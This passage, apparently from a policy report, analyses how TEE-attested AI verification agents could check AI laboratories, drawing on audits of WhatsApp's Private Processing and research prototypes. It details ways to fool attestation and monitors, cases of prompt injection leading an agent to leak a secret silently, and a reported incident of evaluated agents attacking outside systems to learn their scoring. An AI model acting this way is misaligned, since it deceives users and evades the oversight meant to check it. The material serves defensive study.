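|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 8 | 28 |

A second company, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on the same service in the first half of 2025. In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) report 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16, left one for later and accepted the risk of the other four. These overlap only partly with Trail of Bits' 28 findings. For example, only NCC Group reported that the host could attach network connections to the virtual machine, and that private data might leave through them. Since two competent teams with access to the source code found different flaws, there are probably others that neither found. Both teams noticed that Meta's approvals of old software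 never expired, but Hess and colleagues rated this as informational, while NCC Group put it among its three most notable findings.

Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could see messages during processing or that it kept them afterwards. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits attributes the flaws to implementation and deployment, and expects other services built on TEEs to repeat them. The company has since disclosed that in confidential computing systems that use the LUKS2 disk-encryption format, someone with access to the disks could read and change the data.

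### Settings that the measurement left out

When one of WhatsApp's virtual machines started, it read settings and certificates from a disk image that the host supplied and the measurement did not cover. One file on this disk set environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to a program as it starts. Hess and colleagues found that anyone who controlled the host could use that file to make the virtual machine run their own program with full privileges. The attack required no equipment or physical access, and the phone would still have received a valid quote for the approved software.

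The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. The host supplies these as well, so it could use a false table to add a fake device that reads and writes the virtual machine's memory during start-up. Meta replaced its bootloader with one that checks the tables against an expected hash, and the measurement now includes that hash.

Both flaws are cases of incomplete measurement. An agent's verdict y depends on its program P, the records x and its settings θ:

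y = P(x, θ).

If the hardware records only M = H(P), the relying party can check the program but receives the same measurement for every θ.

Suppose the laboratory's agent saves time by skipping jobs below a minimum size, which it reads from a file the laboratory supplies. Both sides expect the minimum to be 10²⁰ operations. The laboratory has done a prohibited run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so it writes 10²⁵ in the file. The agent skips the run, finds nothing prohibited in the records it examines, and answers "no". With the agreed minimum, it would have answered "yes", and its measurement would have been the same.

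Meta's fix for the environment variables would not have prevented this. It permits only a fixed list of variables and limits each value to 50 letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. This stops an attacker from using the file to load a program, but "1e25" still passes the filter. A confidential service can tolerate an unmeasured value that cannot expose data. A verification agent needs a stricter rule, because the relying party must be able to check every value that could affect the verdict. The parties could build the minimum size into the measured program, or the program could add H(θ) to the quote.

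A hash of the settings can itself leave something out. Meta hashed each folder of private files, such as prompts and model weights, by hashing the files separately and then hashing the results in order of file name:

D = H(H(f₁) ‖ H(f₂) ‖ …).

D doesn't depend on the file names. Suppose a folder contains the agreed definition of prohibited training and a discarded draft with looser limits. If someone renames the files but keeps their order, the agent may read the draft as the definition while D stays the same. Hess and colleagues rated this flaw as low severity. They call it resolved in their summary but unresolved in their detailed review of the fixes. Meta replied that the private files contain no code that could run in the virtual machine. That answer is reasonable for a messaging service, but an agent with the wrong definition would give a false verdict without running any unapproved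 code.

A check is also useless if the program carries on after the check fails. Hess and colleagues altered a private file so that it no longer matched its approved hash. The checking software printed an error, but the main service still started. Meta has fixed this, and the service no longer starts when the check fails. Trail of Bits believes that negative testing, in which engineers deliberately feed a system bad inputs, would have caught many of the flaws. The parties to an agreement could test their agent in the same way before relying on it. They would change each file and argument that the host supplies, one at a time, and look for cases where the verdict changes but the quote does not.

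### Whether the quote describes the right machine

A quote also has to be tied to the encrypted channel, or the laboratory could obtain it from one server and answer from a second. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company has revised twice, describes how the service makes this link. For every connection, the attested program creates a new key pair inside the TEE and, in simplified form, the hardware signs

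σ = Sign(d, M ‖ H(pk) ‖ H(B)),

where d is the attestation key, M is the measurement and pk is the new public key. B is a bundle containing the phone's nonce and the approvals for the software that the machine has loaded. The phone then checks that whoever is at the other end of the encrypted connection holds the private key that matches pk. The laboratory's second server would fail this test, because the private key never left the first one.

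The version of Meta's system that Trail of Bits audited bound the key to the quote but left out the nonce, a random number from the phone. Hess and colleagues point out that anyone who extracted the private key once could then have shown the same quote to every later user, from any computer. The phone did not check whose processor had signed the quote, so an attacker could have bought a processor and extracted the key in private, using a physical attack too slow or conspicuous for a guarded data centre. Meta now includes the nonce in each quote.

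Meta has only partly solved the problem of showing whose processor signed an attestation. Stolen keys from compromised AMD chips were already available online, and AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips. Meta has begun to publish the certificates of its own chips in a log. An outsider could use the log to spot a key known to be stolen, but could not tell whether someone had tampered with a chip before Meta enrolled it.

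The phone's firmware check was also easy to evade. It read the version number from the quote, where the firmware fills it in, so compromised old firmware could report a current version number. AMD's certificate for the chip's attestation key also contains a version number, which the firmware cannot alter, and Meta's software now compares the two. The comparison works only if old firmware cannot sign with the keys of newer versions, and BadFuse removed that protection on AMD's Milan processors.

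The model runs on the graphics processor, which needs its own attestation. Hess and colleagues found that Meta had switched on the confidential mode of its NVIDIA chips but never checked their attestation. An engineer could have installed a device that posed as a protected graphics processor and copied everything sent to it. In a verification agent, such a device could also return whatever answer the laboratory wanted, and the quote from the main processor would still be correct.

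To fix this, the virtual machine should obtain a signed report from the graphics processor, trace its certificate to NVIDIA's root key, confirm that the certificate has not been revoked, and compare the chip's measurements with the values NVIDIA publishes. According to Meta, the virtual machine now runs these checks at startup and shuts down if any of them fails.

Large models are still a problem because they need several graphics processors, and the link between NVIDIA's Hopper chips is not encrypted. Meta considers the risk somewhat lower because the link is fast and there is no commercial equipment for intercepting it. These obstacles may not last, since equipment for intercepting memory traffic also seemed expensive until Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the link.

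The phone checks only the first machine it contacts, which Meta calls the orchestrator. The orchestrator checks the machines that run the models. A relying party using this design would never see the model's quote, so it would have to review the orchestrator's checking code as carefully as it reviews the agent. At the time of the audit, that code did not distinguish one kind of approved machine from another, so a request meant for the model that screens answers could have gone to the model that writes summaries. Meta has since restricted which approvals each program accepts, though Hess and colleagues recommend that programs also specify the exact kind of machine they want.

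### Tracing the program back to its source code

A measurement identifies a binary, the file of machine instructions that the processor runs, but people review source code. Somebody has to show that one came from the other. Compiling the same source code twice often gives different binaries, for instance because the compiler records the time or picks up a newer version of a library. A reproducible build, like the one in the *Double Blind Evals* scheme, removes these differences, so anyone can compile the published source code S and test whether

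H(Build(S)) = M.

If the values match, a review of S is also a review of the program in the TEE.

WhatsApp's virtual machines failed this test. An engineer compiled the bootloader by hand, and the build process fetched it from internal storage. Hess and colleagues concluded that one engineer could have inserted malicious code that even Meta's other security staff would probably never find. They give the example of a bootloader altered to compare only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. An attacker could then find a malicious file that passes the comparison in about 2³² (4 billion) attempts instead of about 2²⁵⁶. The altered bootloader would behave exactly like the original in normal tests.

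Meta responded with automated builds and build provenance, a record of the source code and process that produced each binary. These measures make it harder for an employee to substitute a file unnoticed, but outsiders still have to trust the company that runs the build system. With a reproducible build, they could check the result on their own computers, but Meta's images were still not fully reproducible when the audit ended.

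Transparency logs address the risk that the operator might run a different version of the program from the one outsiders reviewed. WhatsApp's phone app therefore accepts only software whose hash appears in a public log, which the internet company Cloudflare maintains and signs. Meta could still publish a malicious program, but doing so would leave a lasting record for researchers to find. A treaty partner could act on a false verdict long before researchers found that record.

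The log had weaknesses of its own. Phones originally accepted entries from any of Meta's logs, including test logs that nobody monitored, until Meta fixed this. Cloudflare also signed each edition of the log separately, with nothing to connect it to the one before. If Cloudflare and Meta colluded, they could show different histories to different researchers, who would have to compare every edition to notice. Hess and colleagues recommend putting the previous digest into the next one:

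Dₙ₊₁ = H(Dₙ ‖ Tₙ₊₁),

where T is the new entry. Two researchers whose latest digests match would then know that they had seen the same history. In its revised white paper, Meta still describes the log as a simple one, without the tree of hashes that stronger logs use.

Meta's phones accept any software of the right type that is in the log, has not expired and is not on a list of revoked versions. This lets Meta release a new system image every week. Under the same rule, a laboratory could log a weaker agent and use it the next day. The relying party in a treaty should accept only the exact hash it has agreed to, even though this slows urgent security updates.

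### What outsiders can inspect

Meta divides the items in its log into five types. It promises to release the binaries, the revocation lists and the identities of its machines to researchers it considers eligible, sometimes after a delay of up to 90 days while suppliers fix a flaw. It keeps the models and the system prompts private. This is defensible for a messaging service, since a prompt has no obvious way to send data to Meta, although a model might. Hess and colleagues note that Meta could train the model to give unusually long answers to messages containing certain words, and then watch the size of the encrypted replies. In a verification agent, however, the prompt contains the definition of prohibited training and the model applies it, so Meta's policy would hide the two parts that the relying party most needs to examine.

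Gloria Z sees a common pattern in the published designs of Meta, Apple, Google and Tinfoil, a provider of private AI services. In each, the user's device checks an attestation quote, as phones running WhatsApp do. For the check to be meaningful, each company also has to provide a transparency log, a way to audit the source code, or both.

A log lets outsiders confirm that everyone is using the same program, and specialists can take the binary apart, but a single malicious instruction is very hard to find that way. Source code is much easier to read, but without a reproducible build it may not be the code that is running. Meta provides the log and the binaries, and has moved some components to open-source software, such as the program that runs its language model. Its private prompts and models don't meet Gloria Z's standard that every part of a deployment should come from something the public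 can audit. She also notes that companies want their software to be auditable without giving away proprietary techniques, so commercial pressure alone may not get Apple, Meta or Tinfoil to fully meet that standard.

### Applying the audits to an inspected laboratory

The audits describe Private Processing as it was in the first half of 2025, and Meta has changed it since. The applications now run in containers, which are separate compartments inside the virtual machine. This was only a proposal during the Trail of Bits audit, and Hess and colleagues commented on the plan without testing it. They warned that a malicious application that escaped its container could produce false measurements of the containers, and called this a significant change to the threat model. NCC Group included containers in its review. Meta has also added web search, which neither team lists in its scope and which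 creates a new reason to send data out of the TEE. If a treaty relied on one review at signing, that review would soon no longer describe the software in use.

The company under review commissioned each audit and agreed to publish it. This probably helped the auditors, who might not have obtained the source code otherwise. But it also skews the published record towards companies that expected to do reasonably well, so these two reports can't show how secure the average confidential AI service is.

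The bigger difference is the adversary. Trail of Bits considered Meta engineers with long-term physical access to the machines, but it excluded specialised physical attacks on the processors, sabotage by the chip makers, prompt injection, and collusion between Meta and either Cloudflare or Fastly, the company that hides users' addresses from Meta. A state that wanted a false verdict could attempt any of these.

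Bakos Lang and colleagues considered hardware attacks and judged them improbable if Meta checked that the processors were its own, partly because an attacker would need physical access, custom tools, insider knowledge or advanced skills, and time to experiment. A laboratory under inspection could have all of these, and it would own the processors. Their report is dated August 2025, two months before Chuang and colleagues disclosed TEE.fail.

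Meta also relies on internal code review and access controls to limit some of the flaws it has not fixed. These help against a dishonest employee, because an honest colleague may notice the tampering. They give a relying party very little protection if the laboratory itself wants to cheat, since the reviewers work for the laboratory.

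## Prototype verification agents and their tests

Since 2025, several research groups have built prototypes that come closer to a verification agent than Private Processing, which Meta built to summarise messages rather than judge records. Most run a program inside a TEE. The program examines confidential material, such as a model or source code, and gives outsiders a result they can trace to the hardware. The groups mostly tested their prototypes on honest data, so they have learned more about accuracy and speed than about how an agent performs when the inspected party wants a false verdict.

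### Testing a model that its owner keeps secret

When an auditor tests a company's model, both the model and the test questions are secret, so neither side wants to reveal theirs first. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) let both sides put their secrets into a trusted execution environment (TEE) instead.

The company and the auditor each check the TEE's quote, then send the model and the test in encrypted form. The program runs the test in a sandbox, a compartment that stops the model and the test code from interfering with the rest of the TEE, and releases one overall score. In simplified form, the hardware then signs

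σ = Sign(d, M ‖ H(model) ‖ H(test) ‖ score),

where d is the attestation key and M is the measurement of the program. The TEE publishes the result in a public log. A customer who later uses the model through a TEE can check that its hash matches the one in the log, so the company can't have one model tested and sell another.

The researchers tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the model scored 51.4% in the TEE and 52.6% on an ordinary processor, while an uncompressed version scored 58.9% on a graphics processor. The TEE itself therefore reduced accuracy only slightly. The researchers attribute the larger gap to compressing the model and shortening its context.

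The prototype uses Nitro Enclaves, a TEE that Amazon both designs and operates, so everyone involved has to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues argue that memory encryption keeps out an attacker with physical access, though TEE.fail later defeated that protection on Intel and AMD servers. To rely less on any one manufacturer, they suggest running the same audit on several makers' TEEs and letting each party decide which quotes to trust. A relying party that required all the results to agree would be much harder to deceive. But the model and the test would then be in several TEEs, and a flaw in any one could expose both.

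### Simulated tampering

Many AI agents have a guardrail, a program that screens requests and answers for unsafe content. Someone using an agent over the internet can't tell whether its operator has really switched the guardrail on. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, put the guardrail inside a measured program that handles everything going into and out of the operator's private agent. For each answer, the hardware signs the program's measurement together with a hash of the user's request x and the answer r:

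σ = Sign(d, M ‖ H(x, r)).

The researchers then changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the agent's answer in another 100. The checks caught every change. The altered code produced a wrong measurement, the altered attestations had invalid signatures, and the altered answers had wrong hashes.

This test was useful for finding programming mistakes, but any correctly implemented hash and signature should catch all three. A laboratory that wanted to cheat would more likely forge the whole quote with a stolen key, or leave the program unchanged and feed it false data. Jin and colleagues exclude the forgery by trusting Amazon.

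Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should present their system as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the two guardrails they used, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was harmless. The system would still have produced a valid proof for each of these mistakes. The guardrail also has to be open source for users to recognise its measurement, which lets a dishonest operator study it and look for ways around it. The operator's own agent also runs inside the TEE without being measured. If that agent can execute commands there, it might bypass the guardrail, so the researchers suggest restricting it to text prompts.

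Llama Guard ran outside the TEE, on a commercial service that the measured program called over the internet, so the attestation covered the code that made the call but not the model. A relying party that accepted a verification agent built this way would have to trust the company to run the right model.

### Agentic Witnessing step by step

Rowstron gives each of the three roles in an inspection to a separate AI agent. The relying party's agent turns a broad question into a series of simple ones. The inspected party's agent supplies files on request. The verification agent runs between them in the TEE and may answer only true, false, unsure or error.

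Suppose a relying party uses this system to find out whether any of the laboratory's million records describes prohibited training. The laboratory first signs a ticket that limits the session, for example to 40 questions with 50 file requests per question. The ticket also contains the time and a random number. The laboratory then starts the verification agent, and the hardware signs a quote that covers the agent's measurement, its new public key and the ticket.

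Before the first question, the laboratory hashes every file and sends the agent a signed list of the hashes. If C is the hash of that list and T is the ticket, the session's log starts with

L₀ = H(C ‖ T).

The relying party checks the quote and sends a question, perhaps whether any job used more than 1,000 chips. To answer it, the agent can list the laboratory's files, search them or read one. After each request qᵢ and reply aᵢ, the agent and the laboratory both calculate

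Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁ ‖ qᵢ ‖ aᵢ)

and sign the running value. If a file doesn't match its hash on the list, the agent stops the audit.

Once the agent reaches a verdict, it and the laboratory sign a short certificate for the relying party. The certificate covers the verdict and the latest value of the chain. At the end of the session, the agent also writes a full report of the exchanges and its reasoning, encrypted so that only the laboratory can open it. Both sides keep a copy.

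If the laboratory changes one record after the audit, that record's hash changes, and so do C, L₀ and every later value. To hide the edit, the laboratory would need the agent's signature on the new values, but the agent created its signing key inside the TEE for that session only. An investigator who compared the edited files with the signed chain would find a mismatch.

The chain can't show that the records were true, because C is only a hash of whatever the laboratory supplied. If the laboratory removes a training run from the true records x, leaving x′, the chain can start from H(x′) just as well as from H(x), because the calculation doesn't depend on what the chips did. The chain would still be useful if other evidence of the training run turned up, because the laboratory couldn't then claim to have submitted x.

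An investigator would also need the laboratory's cooperation, since the relying party can't decrypt its own copy of the report. A laboratory that had cheated might say it had lost the key.

### How well the agent judged

Rowstron tested the system on the public code for 21 computer science papers, which he treated as if it were secret. The first two questions were whether the code did what the paper described and whether there was good evidence that the paper's results came from that code. Given the right paper, the system answered yes to 37 of these 42 questions. Rowstron inspected the other five and thought the system was probably right about them too. Given the wrong paper, it answered no to all 42.

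Another test used an earlier draft of Rowstron's own paper. The draft described limits on the number of questions, but he had not yet added those limits to the code. The system reported that they were missing.

It was less reliable on three questions that called for more judgement: whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. The choice of paper shouldn't affect any of these, yet 18 of the 63 answers changed when Rowstron swapped the papers. He considers them borderline cases. If an agreement depended on similar judgements, a verification agent could reach different verdicts on the same records on different days.

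At least one mistake was more serious. The system reported that one project's code was complete and tested, but a coding tool with full access found that the source files were empty. The system had already answered that this code did not implement the paper, but the verification agent could not use that answer because it keeps no memory between questions. The coding tool gave a different answer from the system in 11 of 105 cases, all on the three questions that needed more judgement. Other mistakes may have gone unnoticed, because the tool ran on the same Gemini model as the agent and Rowstron did not check every answer by hand.

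Rowstron's computer did not support a TEE, so he emulated both the TEE and its attestation. The agent sent the files it read to Google's remote model, though his design also allows a smaller model, with somewhat weaker reasoning, to run inside the TEE. The code came from researchers who had no reason to deceive the agent, so the results are probably the best that could be expected from an inspection of a laboratory.

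### Attesting the parts of an agent

A verdict depends on the agent's model, prompt and tools, and different organisations may supply each of them. A single hash of the whole system would reveal that something had changed but not what. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, measure the parts separately. Their system, Omega, combines the measurements into one identity for the agent, which in simplified form is

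I = H(platform ‖ model ‖ adapter ‖ prompt ‖ tools),

where each term is itself a hash. (An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular task.) Omega measures the platform once and reuses the result, so a new prompt doesn't require it to measure everything again.

With this design, a relying party could see that only the prompt containing the definition of prohibited training had changed since the last inspection, and review that prompt without repeating the rest of its checks. The party would still miss a settings file that nobody listed as a component. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves properly if its hash matches, and they exclude physical and side-channel attacks.

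In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) present what they describe as the first working version of the kind of environment that Shumailov and colleagues proposed. It runs on an Intel TDX server with an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor in confidential mode, so the model and the records stay inside a real TEE. For each answer, the TEE signs a hash that links the model, the prompt, the private records and the answer. It can also sign a statement that the model read every record in a database in a fixed order. This would assure the relying party that the agent had not skipped any of the laboratory's records, but not that the laboratory had submitted all of them.

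Duddu and He tested whether hostile questions could extract secrets from someone else's data. Three small models answered questions about a private document, and hostile questions made two of them reveal protected details every time. Duddu and He then retrained the models to resist such questions, and added another model to check each answer and a step to rewrite any answer that revealed too much. These changes reduced the attacks' success rate to 3% or less, or 5% for questions that asked for the details indirectly, and made the answers only slightly less accurate. However, the same model, Qwen3-8B, both checked the answers and judged whether a paraphrased secret had got through, so it may have missed the same leaks both times.

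These attacks threaten the laboratory's secrets, not the verdict. An agent that can answer only yes or no needs the defences less, because it can't write out confidential text.

### Recording what leaves the TEE

Some agents have to send information out, for example to search the web. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) allows this only after the agent has recorded exactly what it will send, to whom and why. A second TEE keeps the log, and the person whose data the agent is using can read it later. If the log does not confirm an entry, the agent cannot send the data.

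In one demonstration, a web page tricked the agent into sending a user's secret to an outside address. The agent did not mention this in its reply to the user, but the log contained the message. In a larger test, all 13,402 requests that agents made to outside tools matched an entry in the log. When the researchers deliberately made the log fail, the agents sent nothing. A laboratory could use such a log to confirm that a verification agent had sent the relying party only a verdict.

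The design also prevents an operator from writing entries in one log and showing users a different one. Each agent is tied to the public key of a single log, and users check that key before they submit any data.

Shiina and colleagues assume that the operator would take private data if nobody could find out, but would not cheat in a way that users could detect. Cryptographers call this a covert adversary. The assumption is reasonable for a company that would lose customers if caught, but a state that expected only mild consequences might cheat anyway. The operator could also destroy the log, and users might be unable to tell sabotage from a crash. A relying party would be wise to treat a missing log as a failed inspection.

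### Speed and cost

The groups measured overhead against different baselines, so their figures can't be ranked against each other.

| Prototype | Hardware | Model | Measured overhead | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Amazon Nitro Enclaves | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 times the cost per token | Same model on an ordinary processor |
| Jin and colleagues | Amazon Nitro Enclaves | Remote models | 25–38% more time; 18.5 times the hourly server price | Same agent on a small server without a TEE |
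| Rowstron | Emulated TEE | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, remote | 20–85 minutes per audit | None |
| Duddu and He | Intel TDX, NVIDIA H100 | Three models of 7–9 billion parameters | Under 0.2% for attestation; 8.6 seconds to check each answer for leaks | Same model already in a TEE |
| Shiina and colleagues | AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA H100 | Qwen3-32B | 0.44% more time | Same agent in a TEE without the log |

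The first row omits the largest cost, which arose because the TEE that Schnabl and colleagues chose required them to run their model on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. By their prices, 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without a TEE and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The TEE was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the graphics processor. The paper gives 21.7 for this comparison, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor without a TEE. The model in the TEE ran at only 1.84 tokens a second, so a million workload records of 100 tokens each would take nearly 21 months.

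Graphics processors with a confidential mode avoid most of this penalty. Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which running a model in a TEE added less than 7% overhead. But reading every record with a model is slow on any hardware. In their tests, the fastest model took 1.9 seconds a record, so a million records would take one graphics processor 22 days, and they consider their method impractical for more than 100,000 records. An agent would therefore need to skip jobs below a minimum size, and the measurement would have to cover that minimum.

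### Remedies when the records mislead the model

Text that an inspected party submits can mislead the model that reads it, even if the program, the hardware and the signatures are all sound.

The simplest remedy is to restrict what the model can say. Rowstron's agent filters every answer to allow only the four permitted words, so the answers in a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. Duddu and He also make the model produce the same number of tokens every time, because response time could reveal something about the records. These limits protect the laboratory's secrets but do little to make the verdict correct, since the model can still answer "no" when the true answer is "yes".

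Another approach is to clean the records before the model reads them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes software that strips out hidden text, unusual characters and document metadata, and flags passages that look like instructions. The software hashes each document before and after cleaning and reports anything suspicious, so an auditor can see what it changed. According to the paper, prompt injection is still an open problem. The cleaning happens outside the TEE, on the funding agency's computers. That is acceptable when the applicant is the one who might cheat, but a laboratory that cleaned its own records could delete evidence at the same time. For a verification agent, the cleaning should therefore take place inside the TEE.

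Rowstron's list of hashes also helps against misleading text, because the laboratory has to put the text in place before the audit begins and can't adapt it to the questions. The relying party can ask the agent to search for such text. If the laboratory hides a file from the search and the agent later reads it, the agent can detect the omission and stop the audit.

The parties could also have several models vote. Suppose a misleading record fools each of five models with probability p, and the models fail independently. The chance of fooling at least three is

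10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵,

which is less than 1% when p is 10%. Independence is hard to achieve, though. Many models learn from similar data and have similar weaknesses, and a laboratory with copies of all five could practise until it had a record that fooled three of them.

To prevent this practice, the relying party could keep its model secret by loading it into the TEE in encrypted form, as companies do in Schnabl and colleagues' protocol. But the laboratory would then have to trust a model it could not examine. Such a model might be designed to leak information through its answers, for instance by making a false accusation whenever it detected a particular training technique. A vote among models from auditors in different countries would limit this, because several auditors would have to collude.

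### Signed plans, appeals and a log of attempts

A prototype called auditor-in-a-box, released as open-source software in 2026, adds a procedure for disputes. The parties first agree on and sign a plan that lists every input, code step, prompt and permitted output. An open model then carries out the plan in a confidential virtual machine. For now the software is a demonstration that runs example plans from start to finish. The design assumes that the hardware is trustworthy and that both parties are covert adversaries.

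A signed plan prevents the relying party from quietly widening the question and the laboratory from weakening the definition of prohibited training. It also covers the settings missing from the measurement in Meta's system, if the parties include them in the plan. It does not protect against misleading records, but the parties can test the prompts on invented records before they sign.

If the agent flags a harmless job, the laboratory can appeal by submitting further evidence or proposing another question whose answer would show that the job was harmless. The agent considers the appeal inside the TEE under prompts that both parties have signed, so neither party can use the appeal to extract data or extend the inquiry.

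If laboratories can appeal, the parties can set the agent to flag records more readily. An agent that wrongly flagged one record in 10,000 would produce about 100 false alarms in a million records. This would be intolerable if every flag counted as a violation, but manageable if the laboratory could clear them. A more sensitive agent should miss fewer real violations, which matters because no laboratory will appeal when the agent misses one.

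A dishonest laboratory could also keep appealing until one appeal succeeded. If each appeal has a 2% chance of clearing a real violation, the chance that at least one of 50 appeals succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The design therefore includes a public log of every appeal, including rejected ones, with a brief description of each successful change. A long series of rejected appeals over the same job would look suspicious next to an honest laboratory's log, which would show an occasional correction.

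The log records only attempts made inside the TEE, so a laboratory that rehearsed on its own copy of the model would appear in the log with a single successful appeal. A limit on the number of appeals has the same weakness. The log is more useful against a laboratory that can't reproduce the agent's behaviour exactly, for example because the relying party has kept one of the models secret.

### Submitted records or direct queries

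In auditor-in-a-box, each party uploads its own data. One objection is that this makes tampering too easy. The agent should instead connect to the data centre and make many queries itself. For example, it could query the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, for the jobs that ran last month and compare the results with records from other systems.

A laboratory that uploads its records can cheat by preparing one false set. Cheating would be harder if the laboratory couldn't predict what the agent would ask, because it would have to keep the false version consistent across every system the agent can reach. Rowstron's agent provides only part of this protection, because it chooses which files to read but the laboratory decides which files are on the list.

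Querying the scheduler directly would not rule out falsified data, because the laboratory also controls the scheduler. An administrator who can edit an exported file can probably edit the database it came from, or connect the agent to a copy prepared for the inspection. The agent's quote would look the same in each case. Giving an outside program access to live systems is also riskier for the laboratory. The agent may also need the laboratory's staff to explain how a particular scheduler records its jobs, which gives them another opportunity to mislead it.

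One compromise would combine the agent with a human auditor. The auditor would start with broad access to the laboratory, find out which systems matter, and write queries for the agent to run on them regularly. One yes-or-no answer a week would reveal at most 52 bits a year. The auditor would return occasionally to check that the agent was still connected to the real systems and to look for activity that the queries did not cover.

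This brings back the human inspector, and one reason for using an agent was that inspectors remember what they see. A company might accept an inspector from an independent auditor, but a state is less likely to accept one from a rival. Between visits, the laboratory could also switch the agent to a false data source, unless equipment outside the laboratory's control provided evidence of where the data came from.

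## Falsified inspection data in other fields

From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and changed how the engine ran during them. The regulators' instruments correctly measured the exhaust during the test, but the same cars produced much dirtier exhaust on the road.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

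American regulators test a car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers in a laboratory, while it runs through a fixed sequence of speeds. They publish the sequence, so every manufacturer knows what a test looks like.

The US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen includes a statement of facts that the company accepted as true. In about 2006, supervisors realised that they could not produce a diesel engine that would both meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers. Engineers working for them wrote software that recognised the published sequences. If E is the car's emissions, then

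E = E_test if the software detects a test, and E = E_road if it does not.

The vehicles' emissions were within the legal limit in the laboratory test but were sometimes 35 times the limit on the road. Repeating the laboratory test a hundred times would give a regulator a more precise measurement of laboratory emissions but no information about road emissions. A verification agent connected to a database prepared for the inspection would have the same problem, however many queries it ran.

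The software did not always distinguish a test from ordinary driving. When parts began to fail in 2012, engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They made the software check whether the steering wheel was turning, because it stays still during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new software during maintenance of cars already in use, and its employees told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

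Cheating of this kind depends on recognising the inspection. A car that mistook a test for ordinary driving would have failed it, while the opposite mistake wore out the car's parts. Inspectors can therefore make cheating harder by making an inspection look like ordinary use. AI systems may also try to find out how a test works. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an August report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that in July 2026 agents under evaluation attacked outside systems, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them.

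### How the software came to light

Researchers at West Virginia University measured the on-road emissions of three vehicles in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation. Two, both Volkswagen diesels, emitted up to about 40 times the laboratory limit. Volkswagen's software had no laboratory test to detect, and the company did not control the measurements.

Volkswagen employees learned of the road measurements in March 2014. The measurements showed that something was wrong but not what had caused it, and the company used that uncertainty to delay. California's air regulator asked increasingly specific questions and ran its own tests. Volkswagen's supervisors decided to appear cooperative while hiding the software, and employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems. Regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models, which Volkswagen could not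 sell without certification. On 19 August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told the regulator that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road. Volkswagen admitted to the software two weeks later.

Some engineers had objected to the software in 2006, but a supervisor decided to continue and told them, in effect, not to get caught. Nobody told American regulators for nearly nine years. A relying party should welcome whistle-blowers but can't count on one coming forward in time.

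The regulator had less success when it relied on what the company told it. In January 2015 it asked whether Volkswagen's larger diesel engines, which Audi had developed, had the same problem. In March, Audi employees said they did not, and the regulator approved the 2016 models the next day. These engines also had software that reduced emissions during tests. On the road it injected less of the fluid that removes nitrogen oxides, which let Audi fit a smaller tank and leave more room in the boot. In November, after the federal regulator accused it, Audi conceded that the engines contained one illegal device. It did not disclose the parts of the software that affected the fluid until May 2016.

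Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes. One was obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents when they expected an order to preserve them. The company later recovered large portions of the deleted material. It agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. The US Department of Justice put the number of vehicles at about 590,000, so the fine and penalties together came to roughly $7,300 per vehicle. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported an estimated total cost of $21 billion, including repairs and buybacks.

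The road measurements would have been useless if Volkswagen had supplied them. The closest equivalent for an AI laboratory would be a record of the data centre's activity from equipment the laboratory does not control.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Unlike the inspectors Volkswagen deceived, some inspectors don't try to get the right answer. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visits three times a year to measure the factory's air and water pollution. Under the original rules, the factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

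In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether different rules would produce more honest reports. Working with the state's regulator, they studied all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

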